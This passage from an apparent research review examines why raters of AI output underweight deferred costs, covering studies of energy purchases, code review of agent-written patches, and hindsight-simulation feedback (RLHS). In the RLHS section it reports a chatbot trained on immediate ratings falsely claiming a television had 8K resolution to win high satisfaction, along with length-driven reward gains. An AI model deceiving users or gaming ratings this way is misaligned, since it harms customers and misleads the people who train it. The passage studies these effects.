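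In the online experiment, seeing the figures helped briefly. Immediately afterward, people said they were slightly more likely to buy the more economical of their two cars, a change equivalent to going from 25 to 25.2 miles per gallon. Yet they rated fuel economy 0.56 points less important on a ten-point scale than the control group did. Learning which car is cheaper to run can make it more attractive even if the buyer decides that fuel matters less than they thought. Four to 18 months later, the effects on people's stated views of fuel economy had disappeared.

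The information may also have concerned the wrong cars. Only 49% of the dealership buyers and 35% of the online buyers bought one of the two models they had named at the start. People might have forgotten the figures or not trusted them. Allcott and Knittel accept that these problems could have made their intervention ineffective. The follow-up calls reached only 22% of the dealership shoppers who had completed the first survey.

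A rater who sees a maintenance figure next to a patch is more like the online light-bulb buyers than the car buyers, because the figure is about the exact options on the screen and the rater uses it a minute later. The null result for cars is therefore weak evidence that such a figure wouldn't affect ratings.

### Evidence from car prices

Researchers can also study how car prices respond in a natural experiment, where something outside the researchers' control changes running costs, such as a rise in the price of petrol. If buyers take fuel costs fully into account, an inefficient used car should then lose value relative to an economical one, by as much as the gap between their future fuel costs has grown.

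Suppose a rise in petrol prices adds $200 a year to the difference in fuel costs between two cars, both with ten years of use left. By the formula used for air conditioners, the extra cost is worth about $1,620 today at a discount rate of 5% and $1,150 at 15%. If the difference in the cars' prices changes by $1,150, a researcher who assumes a 5% rate will conclude that buyers count only 71% of the extra fuel cost, while one who assumes 15% will conclude that they count all of it.

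Studies disagree about whether car buyers undervalue fuel economy. Allcott and Knittel cite a 2010 review by Greene of 25 studies that used various methods. Twelve found that buyers undervalued fuel economy, five found that they overvalued it and eight found no systematic bias. More recent papers in economics journals found either no bias or mild undervaluation. So the evidence doesn't show that car buyers ignore fuel costs, and any mild undervaluation could come from discounting, poor information or both.

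### Measuring patience separately

If impatience explains the purchases, people who are impatient about other things should pay less for energy savings. *Individual Time Preferences and Energy Efficiency* (Newell and Siikamäki, 2015) tested this in a survey of 1,217 US homeowners. Participants made hypothetical choices between water heaters with different prices and running costs. They also chose between $1,000 in one month and a larger sum in 12 months, which gave each person a discount rate measured separately from their energy choices. The median rate was 11% and the mean was 19%.

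The researchers also varied the energy label. *Nudging Energy Efficiency Behavior*, an earlier paper on the same survey, reports that the most useful information was how much money a heater would save. Figures for physical energy use and carbon emissions helped less. When the researchers assumed a discount rate of 5%, as US regulators often do, people shown the standard US label undervalued energy savings by a third. When they used each person's own measured rate instead, these people's choices were very close to cost-efficient on average.

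The same choices therefore look like a mistake by the first standard and reasonable by the second. The first suits the question of what the regulator should want, and the second the question of whether buyers are doing what they themselves prefer.

People's measured patience also predicted their choices. For each additional percentage point in their discount rate, they would pay about 1.6% less for lower running costs. This relationship barely changed when Newell and Siikamäki controlled for income, education, family size and other characteristics.

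The effect is smaller than a full discounting model implies. If a heater lasts ten years, its savings are worth 50% less at a discount rate of 30% than at a rate of 5%. The homeowners' choices imply a difference of only 33%. Noise in the measured rates could explain some of the shortfall, since people often answer such money questions differently when asked again.

The homeowners' answers about payback periods are harder to explain by patience. On average, they wanted a more efficient heater to recover its extra cost in 3.5 years. For a heater that lasts ten years, this implies a discount rate of 26% to 38%, depending on whether each year's savings arrive at the end or the start of the year. That is more than twice the median rate they showed for money. Homeowners with double the discount rate of others wanted payback periods only 3% to 5% shorter. Most of the demand for quick payback must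 come from something other than impatience, perhaps a rule of thumb or doubt about the promised savings.

The evidence from real behaviour is mixed. Homeowners with lower discount rates were more likely to have claimed a federal tax credit for energy efficiency, but the link was weak and lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for more characteristics. However, in *Time Preferences and Consumer Behavior*, Bradford, Courtemanche and colleagues measured discount factors with real payments and found that they predict the fuel efficiency of people's cars, as well as smoking, drinking and credit card balances.

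These results support discounting in general more than they support present bias. Newell and Siikamäki placed both payments in the future, so β would reduce both equally and wouldn't affect the measured rates. In their light-bulb experiment, Allcott and Taubinsky used hypothetical money questions to estimate β and δ separately. People who cared more about the future in general (a higher δ) valued the fluorescent bulb more, but those with more present bias (a lower β) didn't value it less.

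This result didn't surprise Allcott and Taubinsky, because most people can pay a few extra dollars for a bulb without giving up anything else today, so the purchase involves little temptation. Present bias can also make people put off buying and installing a better bulb, but the experiment required them to choose on the spot. A rater can't put off the choice between two patches either. However, Bradford and colleagues found that β and δ were each associated with people's behaviour, so present bias may still matter for some decisions.

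People's answers to money questions may also correlate with their purchases because both depend on skill at calculation. Enke and colleagues found that answers about delayed payments partly reflect mistakes in calculation. Someone who struggles to compare $1,000 now with $1,100 later may also struggle to add up ten years of electricity bills, and would look impatient in both tasks. In Newell and Siikamäki's survey, homeowners without any college education had a mean discount rate of 24%, and those with a bachelor's degree had rates 13 to 14 percentage points lower. Controlling for education should remove some of this problem, but people with the same education can differ a lot in how well they handle such calculations.

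The findings on patience and information conflict less than they seem to. Patience can help explain why one buyer pays more for efficiency than another, even if information explains why buyers as a group pay more after they learn the costs. The light-bulb experiment found signs of both effects in the same people. It is still unclear whether giving car buyers better information when they choose a car would change what they buy.

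### From purchases to ratings

Patch A saves 2 hours today but adds 10 hours of maintenance a year from now. A rater who picks it accepts five hours of later work for each hour saved now, which implies a discount rate of at least 400% a year. That is higher than any of the refrigerator rates, but a patient rater who overlooks most of the maintenance would make the same pick.

As a group, car shoppers were roughly right about what a single car costs to run, but many missed the difference in running costs between two models. Raters might likewise know roughly how much maintenance a typical patch needs, but not which of two patches needs more. Asking them only about typical maintenance would then make them seem better informed than they are.

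The evidence on buyers' patience applies less well to paid annotators, because buyers pay their own bills. Even among homeowners, measured discount rates explained only part of their reluctance to pay for efficiency.

Energy costs are also much easier to calculate than the work of maintaining a patch. To calculate fuel costs, Allcott and Knittel needed only a car's official fuel rating, the buyer's mileage and the price of petrol. No comparable rating exists for maintenance, which depends on how the rest of the program changes and who has to work on it. If buyers with access to official ratings often don't know which car uses less fuel, raters probably know even less about how much maintenance a patch will need.

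The information experiments may understate how much a maintenance figure would help raters. They measured the effect of adding to the information that car buyers and light-bulb shoppers could already find on labels or displays, whereas most raters would be seeing a maintenance figure for the first time. But an estimate of 10 hours' maintenance is a forecast, so it is less certain than a $40 saving on electricity calculated from known prices and wattages. Raters might be right to give it less than full weight.

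## Do raters of AI output know about deferred costs, and do they notice them?

A rater can miss the later work an output will require, either because they don't know about it or because they don't think of it. A reminder helps only in the second case. The most useful research on how common each case is comes from studies of code reviewers. Much of it records what reviewers wrote or what code they let into a program, so researchers have to guess what the reviewers knew.

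### What a rater has to know

Suppose all of patch A's later work comes from one duplicate function. The program already has a function that calculates delivery dates, but the AI assistant wrote a second one instead of reusing it. Both give the right dates today, but when the delivery rules change, someone has to update both.

| What happens next year | Extra work |
|---|---|
| The delivery rules stay the same | None |
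| The rules change four times, and the maintainer knows about both copies | 4 × 15 minutes = 1 hour |
| The rules change four times, and each time a different colleague updates one copy and then has to find out why the dates conflict | 4 × 2.5 hours = 10 hours |

Patch A is better in the first two cases because patch B takes 2 extra hours now. To see that the third case applies, a rater has to know that the original function exists, how often the rules change and who will maintain the program. None of this appears in the diff, the display of added and deleted lines that reviewers usually read.

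A reviewer on the team may know all three facts, and a user can at least search the rest of the program for the original function. A paid annotator who sees only the two patches can't find that function, so more checking has no chance of revealing the flaw, however patient or well paid the annotator is.

An experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much this kind of knowledge matters. It tested AI reviewers on five short functions, each with one planted bug. Each bug broke a convention that the code doesn't reveal, from a field such as insurance or aviation. One function worked out the insurance premium for part of a year by dividing by 365, when the convention is to use the actual number of days in the year. For a yearly premium of $3,660 and 100 days of cover, it charges $1,002.74 in any year. That is right in 2027, but in 2028, a leap year, the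 right charge is $1,000.

The AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of these bugs, depending on how obscure the convention was. They could detect a wrong tax calculation from the arithmetic alone. The test included only five functions, and people might do better or worse. But we would expect this pattern if the reviewers lacked the relevant knowledge, since a careful reader can find such a bug only by already knowing the convention.

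Reviewers who belong to a project often have this knowledge. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Khelifi et al., 2026) compares pull requests, which are proposed changes awaiting a project's approval, from AI agents and from people. When people intervened in an agent's pull request, they mostly gave guidance, such as enforcing the project's conventions and explaining its context. An annotator from outside the project couldn't have written many of those comments.

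An experiment that researchers plan but haven't yet run would vary what reviewers know. As *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) sets it out, developers will review agents' changes with one of four sets of material:

- the diff alone
- the diff and the prompt that produced it
- the diff and a short rationale
- the diff and the full record of the agent's session

The researchers will count the defects that reviewers find and the false alarms they raise. If extra material helps, reviewers who see only the diff probably lack information, although the material could also help by directing their attention. For example, a rationale that mentions the delivery-date function would inform reviewers who had never heard of it, but it would also remind those who already knew about it.

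### Is there a deferred cost to notice?

A rater who doesn't mark AI code down for maintenance is underweighting later work only if the code is harder to maintain. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants each received a random one of these solutions and developed it further without AI.

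The second group took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whichever kind of solution they started from, and neither difference was statistically significant. A rater who had given both kinds of solution the same marks for maintainability would therefore have been about right on average.

The result may not apply to the code that people rate today. The experiment took place in late 2024, when developers mostly wrote code with an assistant's help, whereas agents now deliver finished changes. One further round of development may also be too short to reveal costs like patch A's, which build up over several changes.

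Evidence on agents is less reassuring. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, cites a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extended their own programs. Their code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source projects, and its structure had eroded twice as much. The review also cites a study of projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. Development sped up a lot but only temporarily, while code complexity and automatic warnings rose and stayed higher. These are signs of more work later, but nobody has converted them into hours.

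### More copying and milder comments

Researchers have measured the kind of duplication that patch A contains. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, examined 617 pull requests to a single project, crewAI, some from agents and some from people. They used a language model to turn each function into a list of numbers that represents what the function does. They then compared every new function with every function that the project already had. The measure of similarity was the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Each pull request's score is its closest match:

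redundancy = highest similarity between any new function and any existing function

Functions that were only moved or renamed didn't count as new. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

Each figure is an average of closest matches, so 29% is not the share of code that agents copied. A pull request with more new functions also has more chances to score highly. If each new function had a 10% chance of a close match, a pull request with five new functions would have a 41% chance of containing at least one. Some of the gap could therefore come from agents and people adding different numbers of functions.

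Huang and colleagues also looked at how reviewers responded to 3,858 pull requests in popular Python projects. They excluded comments by bots and used a classifier to label the rest as neutral or as one of six emotions. Most comments were neutral, whether the pull request came from an agent or a person. Agents' pull requests drew a larger share of neutral, joyful and sad comments, while people's drew more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Huang and colleagues conclude that reviewers overlook redundancy in AI code because the code looks plausible.

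They may be right, but tone is poor evidence of what a reviewer noticed. A reviewer who writes "Please call the existing function instead" has noticed the problem but sounds neutral. Reviewers who get annoyed with a careless colleague may see no point in getting annoyed with software. The classifier was also trained on general English, so it may misread technical discussion.

The study also measured redundancy in one project and tone in many, without testing whether the pull requests with the closest copies received the mildest comments. The classifier might give the same result whether a reviewer missed the copy, saw it and didn't mind, or politely asked for a change. The findings could therefore reflect missing knowledge, inattention or discounting, and they don't show which.

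### What silence can mean

Even a count of comments about duplication would be hard to interpret. The chance that someone complains about the copied function is roughly

chance of a comment = r × k × n × m

where r is the chance that anyone reviews the patch, k is the chance that the reviewer knows about the original function, n is the chance that they think of it during the review, and m is the chance that they then consider the copy worth mentioning. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Missing knowledge lowers k and inattention lowers n. Discounting lowers m, but so does a reasonable belief that the delivery rules will never change.

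If 10% of such copies draw a comment, it could be that half of the patches were reviewed and only a fifth of the reviewers knew about the original, or that every reviewer knew and thought of it but nine in ten didn't mind the copying.

The first factor is often low. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), many AI-generated pull requests receive no review at all, and AI tools do much of the reviewing on the rest. Khelifi and colleagues found that people intervened in a smaller share of pull requests from agents than of those from people. The median pull request had no comments on specific lines of code, whether an agent or a person wrote it. A project can therefore accept a lot of duplicated code because nobody evaluated it, rather than because a reviewer misjudged it.

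When people do comment, they often mention matters that affect later work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites Haider and Zimmermann's analysis of 19,450 comments on 3,177 agent pull requests, about six each. Besides correctness, the frequent topics were documentation, refactoring, code style, testing and security. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, so a reviewer who asks for it is usually thinking of the people who will work on the code later. In *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?*, a review of 104 academic and industry sources, Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues (2026) write that reviewers can easily overlook problems that cause no immediate failure, which sounds plausible, although these comments show that reviewers don't overlook all of them.

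Another study cited there, of 278,790 review conversations, found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. That doesn't suggest that reviewers approve AI-generated code without scrutiny, though the extra rounds could also mean the code had more immediate faults to fix.

These comments rule out the simplest version of the missing-knowledge explanation, in which reviewers can't see deferred costs at all. We can't calculate what share of these costs reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many the 3,177 pull requests contained.

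### Problems that stay in the code

Another approach is to track problems in code after a project has accepted it. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) did this for about 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 public projects. They ran automatic code checkers on each file before and after a commit to find the problems it introduced, then looked for the same problems in the project's latest version.

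Liu and colleagues found 484,366 problems, and 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one. Nearly nine in ten problems were "code smells", such as unused variables or code that silently ignores every error. These rarely break anything immediately but can make a program harder to maintain. Of the problems they could track, 22.7% were still in the code.

| Time since the problem appeared | Share still in the code |
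|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 22.8% |

Similar shares of old and recent problems survive. This suggests that developers remove most problems within weeks and leave the rest alone, because if they kept fixing the rest at a steady pace, a much smaller share of the old problems would survive. The comparison is rough, since each row covers different commits.

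Project knowledge is probably a minor factor for many of these problems, because anyone who reads a short function carefully can see that it never uses one of its variables. Inattention and tolerance are better explanations. A maintainer may have missed the variable, or may have noticed it and reasonably decided that it does no harm. Present bias may also lead maintainers to keep putting off the tidying. Liu and colleagues have no record of whether anyone reviewed the commits, so r could also be low.

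Some of the issues that stayed in the code are false alarms. Two of the researchers checked 99 cases by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms. If that rate held throughout and every false alarm stayed in the code, they would account for about 14 of the 22.7 percentage points. The true figure must be smaller, since some false alarms disappear when someone rewrites the file.

The study also doesn't compare AI code with human code, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which code smells written by people lingered for a long time too. The AI commits removed slightly more smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added more security and correctness problems than they removed. So the figures don't show that reviewers are especially lenient towards AI, or that projects were wrong to accept these commits as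 a whole.

### Planted flaws

A researcher who plants a flaw knows it is there and can control who looks for it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. People had written the code, but reviewing it is much like reviewing an AI's patch.

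Eighty participants got a version open to SQL injection. The program pasted whatever a user typed into a database command, so an attacker could type part of a command and the database would run it. The other 66 got a version that accepted a number without checking it, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. In both versions, the harm from unchecked input comes later, when someone exploits the mistake.

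After the review, participants read a definition of a security vulnerability and answered questions about their experience with security. The researchers then told them that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and let them look again.

| Flaw | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (80 people) | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
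| Unchecked number (66 people) | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

People found the SQL injection flaw three times as often as the unchecked number. Time preference doesn't explain this, because the code gave no date for either attack and reviewers had no reason to expect one much sooner than the other. The obvious difference is that SQL injection is a textbook case, while the unchecked number has no standard pattern to recognise. The most common explanations from people who spotted the SQL injection were that it was common and easy to see, or that they had come across it before. This fits both salience and knowledge, which are hard to tell apart here because a pattern stands out only to someone who has learned it.

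The code also contained an ordinary bug, which produced a wrong result in an unusual case. In the SQL injection group, 39 people found this bug and 52 found the vulnerability. Reviewers can therefore notice a familiar kind of future harm more often than an ordinary bug.

The warning comes close to separating inattention from missing knowledge. Of the 80 people who missed the vulnerability at first, 20 found it once they knew there was something to find, so they evidently had the knowledge and hadn't used it. The other 60 seem to have lacked it. After the warning, 46% of those who had missed the SQL injection found it, compared with only 13% of those who had missed the unchecked number.

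Neither count is a clean measure, and 60 probably overstates how many people lacked the knowledge. "There is a vulnerability in this code" is a much weaker prompt than "What happens if someone enters a negative number?", and some of the 60 could probably have answered the second question. When they explained why they had missed the unchecked number, they blamed a lack of attention ten times and a lack of knowledge or experience six times. In eight answers, they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

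The figure of 20 for inattention could also be too high. Everyone who looked a second time had been warned, so some of the 20 might have found the flaw just by rereading. This effect is probably small, because nobody who had missed the ordinary bug found it on the second look, though by then they were searching for something else. A few people also said they had suspected the SQL injection the first time but weren't confident enough to report it, and a count of comments would record these as misses.

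### Reminders and checklists

A year later, members of the same team tested what happens when reviewers know from the start what to look for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 developers about 160 lines of code for registering users. The code contained two vulnerabilities. When the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break.

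One group just reviewed the code. A second was told that the researchers were interested in security. The last two groups were told this too and were also given a checklist. One got a general checklist with 22 questions, and the other got one with seven questions that all applied to this code.

| Group | People | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33 | 3% | 21% |
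| Told to focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Same, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

A sentence or two of instruction raised detection of the password leak from 1 in 33 people to 19 in 41. The instruction didn't explain log files or make the harm happen any sooner. This is the best evidence that reviewers can overlook a deferred cost they are able to recognise. People who weren't given the instruction most often explained that they had focused on something other than security.

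Besides redirecting attention, the instruction may have raised V, which in the earlier model of checking is the value to the reviewer of finding a flaw. Three people in the group without the instruction said that finding the MD5 problem wasn't their responsibility. Once the researchers say they are interested in security, finding a flaw becomes part of the task and worth more effort. People who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password leak, as the model would predict. A low V can look like inattention, and we can't tell the two apart from this experiment.

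Neither checklist made a significant difference beyond the instruction. A checklist should have helped if people were missing flaws only because they didn't think of the right question, but many probably didn't know the answer. Lack of knowledge or experience was by far the most common reason people gave for missing MD5 when they had only the instruction. Asking whether a program uses a weak method doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is weak. With only about 40 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a real improvement of up to 20 percentage points.

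An instruction to consider maintenance might help less than this one did. In both experiments, some of the people who missed a vulnerability said they had been looking at readability, structure or good programming practice. Those are maintenance concerns, so many reviewers may already have maintenance in mind. An instruction also can't help with patch A if the reviewer doesn't know about the original delivery-date function. Showing them the function should work better than asking them to think harder.

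Both experiments counted how many flaws people found, which isn't the same as a rating. A reviewer who finds the copied function still has to decide how much it matters, and discounting could affect that decision.

### Looking thorough

Raters may also respond to features that are easier to see than quality. Length is the best-known example. Kadam cites Singhal and colleagues, who found that when systems were trained from human feedback, reward improved largely because responses got longer. They traced this to the reward models.

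This is indirect evidence about raters. A reward model might amplify a mild human preference for longer answers, or raters might prefer longer answers because they contain more useful material. Kadam also points out that nobody had directly studied how this mechanism affects code quality.

Even a mild preference for longer patches could matter for code. Suppose that 40 extra lines raise a patch's score by 0.4 points by making it look more thorough. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would then pick the longer of two otherwise equal patches 60% of the time. If the extra lines are a copied function, they improve the rating even though they cause more work later.

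Time discounting alone can't make raters prefer the longer of two patches that work equally well today, because it can only shrink a later cost, not turn it into an advantage. Raters who prefer the longer patch must either like the length itself or take it as a sign of careful work.

Length probably doesn't explain the milder comments that Huang and colleagues found, because agents and people added almost the same number of lines to each file (23.8 and 23.0 on average). Huang and colleagues suggest more broadly that training on human preferences teaches AI systems to write code that looks correct and helpful, but their data don't test this.

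The evidence for misplaced confidence is more direct. In a user study by Perry and colleagues, which Kadam also cites, people who had an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The participants were writing code rather than rating it, and the result doesn't show whether the polish of the AI's code misled them or they trusted the tool. Either way, the problem was more than inattention. Someone who wrongly believes that a program is secure won't name a flaw when asked about security, and may instead say that the code is secure.

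## What changes when raters see the outcome before they judge?

People who wrongly believe that a program is secure may change their minds after someone breaks into it. With hindsight feedback, raters therefore judge an output only after seeing its real or simulated consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method based on this idea, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a user talks to a chatbot, makes a decision, sees a simulated outcome and then rates the chatbot.

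### A chatbot that helps people buy televisions

The main test is a simulated online shop. Each customer has one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot has the full table of facts, but the customer has to ask about the features.

A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacks the required feature gets −1. If the purchase has the feature, then

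utility = (price of the cheapest option with the feature) / (price paid)

In one example, televisions A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) have 8K resolution. Television B costs $1,010, and its resolution isn't specified. If B turns out not to be 8K, buying C gives a utility of 1, buying A gives 0.77 and buying B gives −1. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended C.

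Two other settings work the same way. In one, the chatbot recommends restaurants, which differ in features such as vegan options. In the other, it recommends online courses, which may offer a certificate.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of rating with two averages. In simplified notation:

foresight value = sum of b(s) × U(s) over all possible states s

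hindsight value = sum of P(s) × U(s) over all possible states s

A state s is one way the world might be, such as "B has 8K resolution", and U(s) is the utility the user can expect if s is true. The belief b(s) is the probability the user gives to s after talking to the chatbot. P(s) is the probability of s according to a world model, the AI system that simulates the outcomes.

Suppose the chatbot's assurance leaves the customer 95% sure that B has 8K resolution. The foresight value of buying B is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1), or 0.90. If the world model assigns a 10% chance to B having 8K, the hindsight value is −0.80. A false claim can increase an immediate rating by raising the customer's belief, b(s). If the world model doesn't take the conversation as input, the claim can't raise the model's probability, P(s), so training on hindsight ratings doesn't reward the chatbot for making the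 claim, even if the world model is sometimes wrong about the product.

The full definition of utility includes a discount factor, γ, which works like δ in the exponential model. The same γ appears in both values, so any gap between them must come from what the user believes. Liang and colleagues therefore assume that poor prediction causes the gap, and their definitions don't allow for a rater who becomes less impatient once the outcome arrives.

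### Happier customers with worse televisions

Most of the ratings came from Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two shops had given better service. For each setting, Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons and used them to train smaller models as chatbots. They rescaled satisfaction from the usual 1-to-5 scale to between −1 and 1, the same range as utility.

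The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B trained with a reward model. In these hindsight versions, customers learned only about the item they had bought.

| Chatbot trained on | Average satisfaction | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight ratings, outcomes simulated by a smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A satisfaction score of 0.97 is about 4.9 out of 5. Since the lowest possible utility is −1, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while utility fell. The same happened with restaurants and courses, and hindsight ratings again improved utility.

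Liang and colleagues compared the language model's judgements with people's in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each, and the model preferred the same shop as the majority every time. This is a small test, because a model that agrees with the majority three quarters of the time would have a 6% chance of matching it in all ten. They don't describe showing these people any outcomes, so the check doesn't establish that the model reacts to a bad outcome as a person would.

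The main human study is more informative. Half of its 200 participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants read a requirement, chose questions to ask, received answers generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and gave a first rating. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The study counted a return as regret.

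| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two chatbots barely differed, although one served them much worse than the other. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings had no significant correlation with the utility they ended up with.

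### A false belief is enough

This gap can appear without impatience. The chatbot misstated facts that the customers couldn't see, so even a perfectly patient customer would have bought the wrong television and given a high rating. The rating scale used by the language model reserves its top mark for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information", and a customer who can't check the facts can't apply that standard properly.

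Discounting also doesn't easily explain the purchases. Suppose a customer knows that B lacks 8K resolution but gives the future a weight of only 0.1. Buying B is then worth −0.1, which is less than the 0 for buying nothing. Any positive weight gives the same order, unless the customer enjoys the act of buying itself.

A high first rating is slightly easier to reconcile with impatience, since a rater might enjoy the conversation and not care much about a television that arrives next week. But the people in the study had almost no delay to discount, because they weren't going to receive a television and the two ratings were only minutes apart. The median participant finished the whole session in 4 minutes and 54 seconds.

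The study is therefore good evidence that false beliefs can produce a large gap between ratings and outcomes. We can't infer from it how much of the underweighting elsewhere has the same cause, because Liang and colleagues chose a setting with hidden facts. Less is hidden from a code reviewer who can read every line and knows the project.

### Two changes at once

In its abstract, *RLHS* calls immediate ratings "shortsighted feedback" and refers to the hindsight gained by "simply delaying human feedback". "Shortsighted" could describe a rater who can't foresee a later harm or one who foresees it and doesn't care. Hindsight feedback helps in both cases, so an improvement doesn't show which kind of rater gave the immediate ratings.

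The earlier formula gives the drop in a rating as a × q × h × D(t). Showing raters the outcome replaces their guesses about the chance of lost time (q) and the number of hours lost (h) with facts. It also removes the delay, so the discount weight D(t) goes to 1.

Suppose three raters score patch A, and each hour of maintenance they count costs it one point. The table gives the points it loses.

| Rater | Told nothing | Given a forecast of 10 hours next year | Shown that the 10 hours have happened |
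|---|---|---|---|
| Expects 1.5 hours and doesn't discount | 1.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Knows about the 10 hours but gives them 15% of their weight through inattention | 1.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Considers all 10 hours but discounts them to 15% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10 |

A study that compares only the first and last columns gets the same result from all three raters. The forecast separates the discounter from the other two because it tells raters about the outcome while leaving it in the future. It doesn't separate the rater who lacked the information from the one who overlooked it, since a forecast also works as a reminder. The table assumes that raters fully believe the forecast. If they only half believed it, the first two would look like mild discounters, and a full experiment would have to guard against that.

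Liang and colleagues didn't include a forecast condition. They didn't need one, because their aim was to get ratings that match outcomes better, regardless of why the earlier ratings matched poorly.

### Simulating the future of a patch

Hindsight simulation would be harder to apply to code than to televisions. The simulator can look up a television's resolution in the shop's table, but it has to forecast how hard a patch will be to maintain. If the forecast doesn't account for the existing delivery-date function, the simulator will show a year of easy maintenance for patch A, and the rater will learn nothing from it.

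The protection against false claims is also weaker for code. In the shop, the world model doesn't need the conversation to predict the outcome, because the television is the same whatever the chatbot tells the customer. With code, the output is the product, so the simulator must read the patch to predict its consequences. A patch that looks easy to maintain but isn't might mislead the simulator just as it misleads the rater.

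Showing each rater a single simulated future can also lead most raters to pick the worse option. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the team scraps the program before any maintenance is due, and a 30% chance that patch A needs the full 10 hours. Patch A's expected maintenance is 3 hours, so patch B, which takes 2 hours now, is better. But 70% of raters will see a future in which the program was scrapped and A needed no work. If an hour is worth one point, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 88% of these raters will pick A, while almost none of the other raters will. Patch A then wins 62% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to give the worse patch a higher score. Telling every rater that A has a 30% chance of needing 10 hours' work would avoid this.

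Raters may also need to see the outcome of an option they didn't choose. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two qualified, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and got what they needed, with a utility of 0.81. The simulated outcome covered only the purchased item, so it gave the customer no reason to mark the chatbot down for leaving out the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals the facts about every option, which should expose such omissions.

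The last difficulty is how far ahead the simulation has to go. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see N periods of consequences, the value they miss when comparing two outputs is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible results in a single period. Each extra period multiplies this limit by γ. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, a whole year of hindsight lowers it by only 5%. This is a worst case, and a year would be enough to reveal the maintenance of patch A, but the proof gives little reassurance about short simulations when people care about the distant future.

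### Asking the same people again

Researchers can avoid simulation by waiting for real consequences. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting feedback this way and reports a small trial. A browser extension, BITE, prompts users for a rating after a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on one of nine topics, such as shopping, travel or homework. When the user later opens a related email, such as a booking confirmation, BITE shows the original conversation and prompts them for a new rating.

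Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and 71 of them received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first.

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change, on a 5-point scale | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
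| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Most changes were for the worse, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the number of changes. If the 29 changes in clarity were independent, the chance of all of them going the same way would be less than one in 100 million. But the p-value for clarity is 0.068, which is what the standard version of the test gives when just four values all fall. The researchers probably averaged each person's ratings first, in which case as few as four people may account for the whole drop in clarity. Only the fall in trust is significant at the usual 0.05 level, and it wouldn't be after a correction for testing five qualities.

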